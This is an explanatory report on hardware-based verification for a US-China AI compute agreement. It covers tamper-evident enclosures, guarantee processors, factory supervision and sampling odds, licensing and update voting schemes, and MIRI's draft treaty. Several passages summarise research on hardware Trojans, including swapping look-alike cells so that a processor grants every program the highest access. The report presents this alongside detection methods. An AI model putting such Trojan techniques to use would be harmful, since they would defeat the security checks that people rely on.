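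A first agreement that only verified past work might not need the self-destruct feature, which is one obvious means of sabotage. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that for verification it is enough if the enclosures show signs of tampering, so that nobody could secretly open large numbers of them. Disabling the chip becomes necessary when a country makes a binding promise about future use, because the country could otherwise break open the enclosures and use the chips as it wished.

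The guarantee processor could replace the network card that connects an AI chip to other machines. Petrie and Aarne favour this arrangement because the processor would see the chip's traffic without anyone having to trust the chip's internal workings, and a company other than the chip's maker might be able to build it. Unlike a network tap, the processor would sit in the path of the traffic, so a malicious processor could stop the chip.

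Building the processor into new AI chips would make it harder to bypass. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones sometime between 2030 and 2034. Fitting a part to existing chips would be quicker, but their owner could disconnect it more easily. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such part in less than two years.

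### Four ways to agree on a design

Aarne and Petrie consider four ways for rivals to arrive at a design they can both accept:

| Route | Fear it settles | What both sides still have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an existing design | Careless flaws and crude backdoors | The reviewers' ability to spot subtle weaknesses | Experts' time |
| Design a new one together | A weakness that one side planted in the plans | The factory | Years of work and some loss of secrecy |
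| Use two processors that must agree | Spying or false reports by one maker | The comparing circuit and the enclosure | A second processor for every device |
| Build the enclosures for each other's chips | A secret way in for the host | The guarantee processor inside | Two enclosure designs, and limits on the builders' access |

Examining an existing security chip looks cheapest, but commercial designs are often hard to separate from their makers' other secret technology, and companies build them to resist criminals rather than governments. An open-source design avoids much of this, but reviewers could still miss a subtle weakness, as the Dual_EC_DRBG case shows.

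Innocent design choices can also cause suspicion if they go unexplained. DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, relied on tables of numbers whose origin its designers did not fully explain, and cryptographers suspected for years that the National Security Agency had weakened them. In the 1990s, an IBM designer revealed that the team had chosen the tables to resist an attack that was not yet public.

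If the two countries designed the device together, each would have to justify its choices to the other, and they could drop any that neither could defend against the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially valuable for the enclosure, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software or a logic circuit meets its specification but cannot do the same for a physical barrier. However, the DES case suggests that an American engineer who objects to a Chinese proposal might have to reveal a method of attack that the US government wants to keep secret.

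Countries that can't work this closely could use two guarantee processors, one from each side, built to the same specification. Suppose both count the computing done at a Chinese site. If the American processor hid an encryption key in its report, the report would not match the Chinese one and would not leave the enclosure. If the Chinese processor left out a secret job, its report would differ from the American one. A third country could also trust the device, as long as it didn't think the two makers were colluding.

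The two processors would have to produce reports that match bit for bit. Each would sign with its own key, so their signatures would differ, and they would need a signing method that cannot carry hidden messages. The comparing circuit would also have to release reports at fixed times, so that neither processor could send a message by delaying a report.

This arrangement protects against spying and false reports much better than against sabotage. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the device locks down when the outputs don't match, so either maker could stop the chip by making its own processor give a different output. The two sides could reduce this danger by letting a mismatch block only the report. The host would then lose its proof of compliance for a while, but its computers would keep running.

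Both sides would also have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs. It should be far simpler than the processors, since it only has to check whether two sets of bits match. But anyone who could tamper with it could defeat the arrangement. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several enclosures, one inside another, each from a different side.

As an illustration, Petrie and Aarne suppose that duplication raises the device's cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, the devices would then cost $30 million instead of $15 million. They guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. The two-processor version would probably need that support, although 10% of the chip's price is a smaller share of the cost of a whole data centre.

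### Why each side can build the other's walls but not its processor

Under the fourth route, the United States would make the enclosures for chips in China, and China would make those for chips in the United States. Each country would build the enclosures used to verify the other, so it would want them to be as hard to open as possible. The host could guard against hidden functions by keeping the builder away from the enclosure after delivery.

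That works for an enclosure because it does not need to communicate with its maker. A guarantee processor has to read the AI chip's traffic, send reports and accept updates. A version that enforces rules can also stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a maker exploiting a deliberate flaw in the part that handles operating licences, which could let it restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways. Keeping American engineers out of the building would not help if an ordinary-looking update could trigger the flaw.

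The two governments could combine these routes. Aarne and Petrie think existing designs may be good enough for the guarantee processor's logic and software, while the enclosure may need a new joint design. This division seems sensible because the processor's logic is the part experts can check most thoroughly on paper.

### What open plans can prove

Two existing open-source projects could supply part of the design. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit company lowRISC helped to start, publishes designs for a root of trust, the component that a device's other security checks rely on. Caliptra is a similar component for data-centre chips, and its founders include Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia. Chinese experts who distrust these companies can check the designs for flaws. China could also make a copy in its own factory, which would suit the two-processor route.

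But between the published plans and a working chip there are several steps:

1. Engineers write the design in a hardware description language, which looks much like software. Open-source projects publish this.
2. Design programs turn the text into a network of logic gates, then into a layout that shows where every shape on the chip will go.
3. A factory uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils, and prints the chip.
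4. Another company may package the chip and fit it into a device.

Someone could make a change at any step after the first without altering the published text. Baker and colleagues therefore want to compare the finished chip with its layout, and the layout with the published design. For the second comparison, the verifier could rerun the design programs, but these don't always give the same result twice, and for a modern chip they may need 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Alternatively, engineers could work backwards from the layout to the circuit, as companies already do to investigate faults and patent disputes.

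An exact copy of an open-source component such as OpenTitan might be a decoy that controls nothing, while a different circuit on the chip holds the real keys. Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier would have to confirm that the component does its job within the chip. Publishing the plans for one component of an Nvidia or Huawei chip would therefore not be enough if its connections to the rest of the chip stayed secret.

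### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie would put the whole production process under joint supervision. Inspectors from each bloc and security cameras would monitor the factory, and some machines might be locked to one design unless an inspector approved another. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Each processor would go to a randomly chosen testing site, so a corrupt factory couldn't send its doctored chips to a corrupt tester. Tamper-evident packaging would protect the devices in transit.

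The supervisors would then take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for much harsher tests. They would feed the devices unexpected inputs, try to break into them and check that the tamper protection worked. They would also take some apart and photograph the circuits under a microscope, which destroys the chips. Finally, customers would receive a random mixture of the remaining devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a doctored batch.

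Aarne and Petrie want these procedures to be public and would pay outsiders to find flaws in them. They would also invite intelligence agencies to try to compromise the factory and reward those that succeed. Secrecy would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the member governments, which would know the procedures anyway. Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version would make the factory harder to attack than the devices in use. That is plausible, but nobody has tried running a chip factory under the joint supervision of two rivals.

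### What a sample of one in 1,000 can catch

If inspectors have a one in 1,000 chance of choosing any given device, they have a 0.999 chance of missing a particular bad one. Their chance of missing all of *n* bad devices is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, so:

chance of choosing at least one = 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

| Bad devices | One in 1,000 examined | One in 10,000 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
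| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 8,000 | 99.97% | 55% |

A footnote in Aarne and Petrie gives the right formula but mislabels it as the chance that inspectors choose none of the bad devices. For 1,000 bad devices, that chance is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the paper is correct that inspectors would catch such a batch 63% of the time.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that supervisors could save money by photographing only some of the sampled chips. If they photographed a tenth of them, the odds of catching a Trojan that only a microscope could reveal would be those in the column for one in 10,000. All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every bad device they examine. If they recognised only half, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 at the higher sampling rate would fall from 63% to 39%.

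Sampling is still a strong deterrent against mass cheating. To hide the training run in the earlier example by doctoring every guarantee processor, China would need 8,000 bad devices, and inspectors who examined one in 1,000 would almost certainly find at least one. But a leak might take only one doctored device. At the same sampling rate, inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it, and to raise that to 95% they would have to destroy 95% of the devices.

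Random allocation helps against some leaks. Suppose an American agent in the factory wants a doctored device to reach one Chinese site, which will receive 10,000 of the 10 million devices produced. A single doctored device has only a 0.1% chance of going there. The agent would have to doctor 1,000 devices to have a 63% chance that at least one arrived, and would then run a 63% risk that inspectors sampled one. Random allocation doesn't stop an agent who would settle for spying on any site. It also doesn't stop a host from tampering with a device after delivery, because the host can choose any device in its own building. The two sides would have to rely on the enclosure, later inspections and limits on outgoing data to counter those threats.

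### Looking for Trojans under a microscope

Chip designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that perform simple logical operations or store a bit. A factory employee could create a hardware Trojan by adding a few cells or replacing some. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested whether examiners could find such changes on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. Smaller numbers indicate newer and denser processes.

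The researchers couldn't put Trojans into existing chips, so one team made ten changes to the plans for each chip instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A second team, which didn't know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of the chips, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and searched for differences between the images and the plans.

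| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes, even though only one cell in 85,000 had changed. They also raised 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. Some came from dust, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggest that a clean room and better microscopes would improve the results.

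But the test was small. The examiners found all 18 replaced cells on the three older chips, but a method that misses 15% of such changes would still find all 18 about one time in 20. The team that altered the plans also chose the positions at random, whereas a real attacker would look for changes that are hard to see.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, searched the same images for cells that do different things but look almost or exactly alike from the back. They compared the bright dots that mark the vertical connections in each cell and found such cells in all four processes. Most pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal unchanged and one that reverses it. The 28-nanometre process had five pairs with identical patterns of dots, the 90- and 40-nanometre processes had one each, and the 65-nanometre process had a pair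 that was nearly identical.

To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping just two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of access. A similar change to a guarantee processor might let an ordinary program read the processor's signing key. The researchers simulated the altered design but never manufactured it. A tester could also detect their Trojan by trying something that the processor should forbid. A Trojan activated only by a secret trigger would be harder to detect by testing, but it would need many more swapped cells.

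The same researchers developed a better detection method that found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three that the examiners had missed. It reduced false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91, counting only those for replaced cells. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because it misidentified bright spots in the images as connections. No method that relies on the dots can distinguish between cells whose dots are identical.

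Designers can remedy this if they act early enough. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometre processor without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belonged there. The United States and China could agree to exclude such cells from a joint design, and each could check the layout for compliance.

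Several kinds of Trojan would still go undetected. Both experiments covered only changes to cells in the lowest layer, so finding altered wiring above it could mean stripping the chip layer by layer. Ordinary images also miss the changes to the silicon's impurities described earlier. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip. Both studies also assume that the original plans contain no Trojans, which the two governments would have to establish first.

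### Would older factories help?

Older chip manufacturing processes would probably help with the guarantee processor and other small devices, though less than the first experiment suggests. Factories in both countries can make chips at 28 nanometres and above without the advanced lithography machines that China cannot buy. Each side could therefore make its own processor for the two-processor route without depending on a factory in Taiwan.

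Older chips are not always easier to check with a microscope. The 90-nanometre chip produced about 300 false alarms per million cells, more than the 28-nanometre chip's 245, while the two processes in between produced fewer than 20. Older chips also take longer to photograph because their cells are larger. At the speeds in the experiment, a million cells would take about 75 hours at 90 nanometres and 25 hours at 28. However, Dorschel and colleagues found many more look-alike cells at 28 nanometres than in the older processes, and they expect the problem to get worse as chips shrink further.

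An older guarantee processor would also be slower and use more power, so it might have to check samples of an AI chip's traffic instead of all of it. These drawbacks could matter much less in a power meter, a store for signing keys or the circuit that compares two reports.

AI chips cannot move to older processes without losing most of their performance, and they are far too big to photograph in this way. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the H100's lowest layer, even before accounting for its much smaller features. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using many microscopes at once, examining different layers on different copies of the chip, or scanning only the security components. The first two would cost more, and the third would leave most of the chip unexamined.

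For a small processor, 40 nanometres looks like the most promising of the four sizes. The examiners found every change on the 40-nanometre chip with few false alarms, and only one pair of cells was impossible to tell apart. But the experiment used only one chip from each generation, so it can't show whether this result was due to the process or to an unusually clean sample.

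## Who should hold the keys, the data and the power to switch chips off?

Both countries can hold the evidence, as long as each analyses it independently. The power to switch off a rival's chips is much harder to share, and a first agreement would probably work better without it. Even if the two countries build a device that both trust, it matters who controls it, because whoever runs it after delivery can favour one side.

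Suppose American and Chinese engineers have jointly designed a power meter and installed it at the 10,000-chip Chinese site from the earlier examples. The hardware is honest, but the United States runs the system around it. It could then favour itself in several ways:

- With the signing key, it could approve software that takes thousands of readings a second instead of one a minute.
- If its registry listed only 8,000 chips at the site, an honest reading at full load would look like evidence of 2,000 hidden ones.
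- It could fix a security flaw in the meters at American sites months before it signed the same fix for Chinese ones.
- Its analysts could choose how efficient they assume the chips to be, which can decide whether a month's readings leave more than a million chip-hours unexplained or none.

China would have the same opportunities if it ran the system. The remedies are fairly simple for a meter. Both governments could sign every update, keep their own copies of the registry and do their own calculations from the same readings. Sharing control is much harder when a device can also stop a chip.

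### Reporting, fixed rules and discretion

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which hardware only reports from those in which it enforces rules. They treat the power to disable particular chips as a separate addition.

If the hardware can only send reports, the chip's owner knows what each report will prove and can refuse to send it. If China were caught violating the agreement or stopped reporting, the United States would have to respond by other means, such as sanctions or ending its own restraint.

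Under fixed rules, a chip might block the training of a model above an agreed size until the model had passed certain tests. The rules would apply without an order from any official, and no government could drop them by itself. But the chip would have to detect dangerous computations from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on what people later do with the result. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that chips could block a few kinds of training outright, while developers could report test results for other powerful models.

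An official with discretion over licences can refuse them for particular chips. This would help if a country claimed to have lost a shipment that it might have sent to a secret site, since the chips would become useless either way. But the same official could also disable the chips of a company the government disliked. A milder version makes chips work only near an approved landmark server. The server's owner could shut down a whole area but could not single out one customer.

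Enforcement may sound stronger, but Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to cheat would win a race that didn't, cheating pays when:

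*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when *p* is above 74%. With reporting alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately abandon its own restraint, which keeps *p* close to 50%. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly bypassed the locks could advance while its rival's chips stayed locked. It could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock those chips.

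The figures are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If winning were worth 2, cheating would be the better choice above 56%. The model also assumes that losing a race is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth half as much as cooperation, the original threshold of 74% would fall to 61%. Reporting also has a drawback, because every chip would be available for the forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Still, the danger of being the only side with locked chips does not depend on the exact numbers, and both governments would recognize it.

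### Who can refuse a licence?

Suppose every AI chip in both countries needs a new operating licence each month. The effect depends on how many signatures a licence requires:

| Signatures needed | Can one side exempt itself? | Can one side stop the other's chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | No | Yes |
| Either government | Yes | No |
| Three of five officials: two from each side and one neutral | Only if the neutral official signs | Only if the neutral official refuses |
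| Three of five officials: one side controls three | That side can | That side can |

If both governments must sign, the United States could stop all 10,000 chips at the Chinese site within about a month by refusing, even over an unrelated trade dispute. China could do the same to every American data centre. Aarne and Petrie think this mutual veto could give the country that is behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect states to use it regularly. But any quarrel between the two governments could then threaten services that millions of people use.

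If a chip's licence needs a signature from only one of the two governments, each can keep its own chips running without the other's consent. Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement as a protection against abuse, since nobody could disable a chip unless every licensing state refused to sign. The licences would therefore not restrain those states, only companies and other countries that could not get a signature from any of them.

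Requiring three signatures out of five could be a compromise, depending on who appoints the five officials. If the United States, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil each chose one, Washington would need only two friendly governments to license its own chips and refuse China's. If each side chose two officials and the fifth were neutral, the neutral official would decide every dispute. Because a missing signature counts as a refusal, an official who was ill or afraid to choose would in effect side with whoever wanted the chips off. The two countries could instead let licences renew automatically unless three officials objected, but the chip's owner could then block an objection by unplugging the network cable.

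Baker and colleagues offer a way for the verifier to get the information that licences provide without being able to block them. China would license its own chips, but only a small, known group of Chinese chips could issue the licences, and the United States would monitor all communication with that group. If China had declared 10,000 chips and the Americans saw 12,000 licences in a month, they would know to look for 2,000 undeclared chips.

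This seems the best of the licensing schemes for two rivals, but it has weaknesses. If China could copy the signing key out of the licensing chips, it could issue licences in secret. Sabotaging the licensing chips could leave the whole country without licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest storing spares in highly secure places. The scheme also assumes that an AI chip stops when its licence runs out, which depends on the on-chip security that Baker and colleagues consider hardest to achieve.

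### How would the rules change?

The rules enforced by flexHEGs, the tamper-protected processors beside AI chips, would need frequent updates as AI developed and engineers found flaws. Aarne and Petrie start from an arrangement in which a small group of major states, the approvers, must all sign each update. An update expires after perhaps three months, so that chip owners can't keep using old rules. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them can extend the current one.

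Consensus protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the government least worried about a danger decide whether the chips guard against that danger. A supermajority would be faster, but the other members could combine against one state, for example by slowing the type of chip it uses most. If a change needs *k* votes out of *n*, a state or bloc needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) With ten votes and a threshold of seven, blocking takes four votes, so the other seven could still outvote a state with three. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto.

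If chips lock when their rules expire, expiry dates bring back the problem with licences, because anyone who can block both an update and an extension can switch the chips off. With three approvers, a majority could extend the rules, although two of them could still refuse until the third gave in. With only the United States and China, a majority means both. If an extension needs both signatures, each country can shut down the other's chips. If it needs only one, either country could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

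Chips could report which version they are running, but a government could claim to have lost the chips that run the old version. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and does not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

A failed negotiation would do less damage if chips with expired rules fell back on a baseline, a permanent and more restrictive set of rules, instead of locking. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run work that the authorities had already approved, such as models known to be safe. A dispute would then halt the most advanced research but leave many everyday services running. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early flexHEGs, and they doubt that major states would accept an indefinite halt to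 their research.

Another option is a ratchet, which allows the rules only to become looser. Owners could ignore any update that restricted them further, so they would not have to fear new demands from a hostile majority. But they could also refuse an update that fixed a flaw letting them break the existing rules.

None of these voting rules would reassure a country that feared its rival's AI might threaten its security. For that, Aarne and Petrie discuss sovereignty guarantees, which are promises that a state's AI development will not threaten other states. A state might promise not to develop technology that undermines others' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Rules that no government can rewrite alone could help make such promises last. But inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system to verify the nuclear promise over the long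 term. A country that was behind in AI might also bargain away its leverage before anyone foresaw which technology would matter.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most complete proposal for institutions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about an eighth the size of the run in the earlier example. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

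An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

| Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Chip records | Each member state compiles a register and sends it to the technical body, which gives the United States and China everything it receives |
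| Approval of training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse |
| Routine inspections | Member states, coordinated by the technical body |
| Challenge inspections of suspected sites | The council, by consensus |
| Remote disablement, if chips have it | The council |
| Amendments | The council, by consensus |

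Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register its chips, including their locations and any serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could stay in the data centres continuously, alongside cameras and power meters. At military and other sensitive sites, the technical body could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access.

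The consensus rule lets each country hold up the other's medium-sized projects, because either country's inspectors can refuse a training run. Each country could also block challenge inspections of suspected sites on its own territory, because these need the agreement of the whole council. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty council's members vote to stop it. Adopting that default would remove this veto, which is the draft's most obvious weakness. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

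Remote disablement would be lopsided in the same way. The council could switch off American or Chinese chips only if the country concerned agreed, but the United States and China together could switch off anyone else's. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that the draft leaves out, including kill switches that would let each of the two countries permanently shut off the other's clusters.

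Under the draft, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build the banned AI could sabotage or bomb the facilities, but only after other measures had failed. The remaining members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. The draft therefore leaves the power to stop a rival's computers with the individual governments that have the weapons to do it.

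### Who could run the system?

An international agency has the strongest precedent. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and, according to figures Scher and colleagues quote, uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between nuclear material and AI chips. Both have civilian and military uses and concentrated supply chains, and inspectors can count both. But chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up.

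An agency's independence depends on its funding. Under MIRI's draft, the council members pay for the technical body and must agree on its budget, so either could block its funding. A yearly fee of $50 on each of the world's estimated 20 million H100-equivalents would raise about $1 billion. But American companies would pay most of that, so the US government could still cut off much of the money.

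The agency would be difficult to staff because many of the people who know how to examine AI chips work for the companies that make them. It could hire its own experts, as the UN did for inspections in Iraq after the scandal over staff on loan from governments, but both countries' intelligence services would try to recruit them. The agency would also need immunity from the courts and police of its host country. Immunity for its offices would not be enough if it stored its records with an American cloud company, which would have to obey American warrants.

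The agency would still depend on governments for leads. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA acted on intelligence from its members in Iran and North Korea, and they think it would be unprecedented to give an agency an adequate intelligence service of its own. The council could also slowly paralyse the agency by failing to agree on a new director-general or a budget. As a partial remedy, the draft lets the director-general change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

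A company or public body in a third country could hold signing keys or run the trusted cluster that analyses sensitive evidence. Scher and colleagues briefly suggest going further and moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The host government would then have the power to shut that infrastructure down, and the US and China would both have a strong reason to bribe or threaten that government.

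Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by foreign intelligence agencies, shows why it is risky to rely on a company's neutral nationality. A third-country operator would also have to obey local courts and, if it used American technology, might have to obey US export rules. It would probably depend on two customers for its income. It could act quickly when they disagreed, but only because it would have the deciding vote, like the neutral official in the licence example. The two sides could reduce the risk by dividing each key among operators in three countries and requiring two of them to act together, so that anyone who wanted to misuse the key would have to corrupt two operators.

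With parallel national systems, each government would pay its own inspectors, keep its own records and reach its own conclusions. Neither could cut off the other's funding or block its findings. MIRI's draft includes such systems alongside the technical body, because Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis.

Intelligence penetration is a different problem here, since the inspectors may well be intelligence officers. The host would have to assume they were, escort them and limit what left the building. Its laws would also have to give them access and protect them from arrest, but it could still obstruct them by delaying visas. If the two systems reached different conclusions, nobody could settle the dispute. This drawback is limited, because even if an agency ruled on the evidence, each government would still decide for itself whether to stay in the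 agreement.

For a first agreement between the United States and China, parallel systems look better than either alternative. The two countries could add a small joint office to exchange declarations and schedule inspections. This office would not need a secret key or a kill switch. The main drawback is that most other countries could not afford their own system and would have to believe one of the two powers.

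### The rest of the world

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for every member without a vote by the others. Members could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years. A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members, and one that left would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. Either could be attacked if it seemed to be building the banned AI. Critics could reasonably call this a duopoly. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply machines and memory that the AI industry cannot do without, yet none of them would start with a seat on the council.

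Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can react faster. They also argue that a deal binding only those two would fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. The council could admit other states with enough power or leverage. They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, with access to chips as an incentive and sanctions if necessary. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status, so they suggest an arrangement like the one that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites.

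These replies show why the United States and China must be members, but not why they should be able to rewrite the rules for everyone else. Both would also have to consent to any new council member. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fairer arrangement in which smaller states, as a bloc, would hold one of the approvers' signatures. They add that the United States already controls its chip exports on its own, so a shared system could give other countries more say than they have now. That is true if the system gives smaller states a vote, but much less true of MIRI's council.

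Other countries could also receive the evidence, as members of the nuclear test-ban treaty do. That would be acceptable for agreed results such as "pass" or "fail", but hardly for a register of every large AI site in the world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists another model for an AI institution, an access programme like the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. Such a programme could offer computing power to countries that accepted the rules.

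An agreement that bound only the United States and China would avoid most of the objection, at least for a few years. But ChinaTalk estimates that China rents more than a third of its AI computing power abroad. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres in countries such as Malaysia, whose governments could ask for a say in decisions in return.
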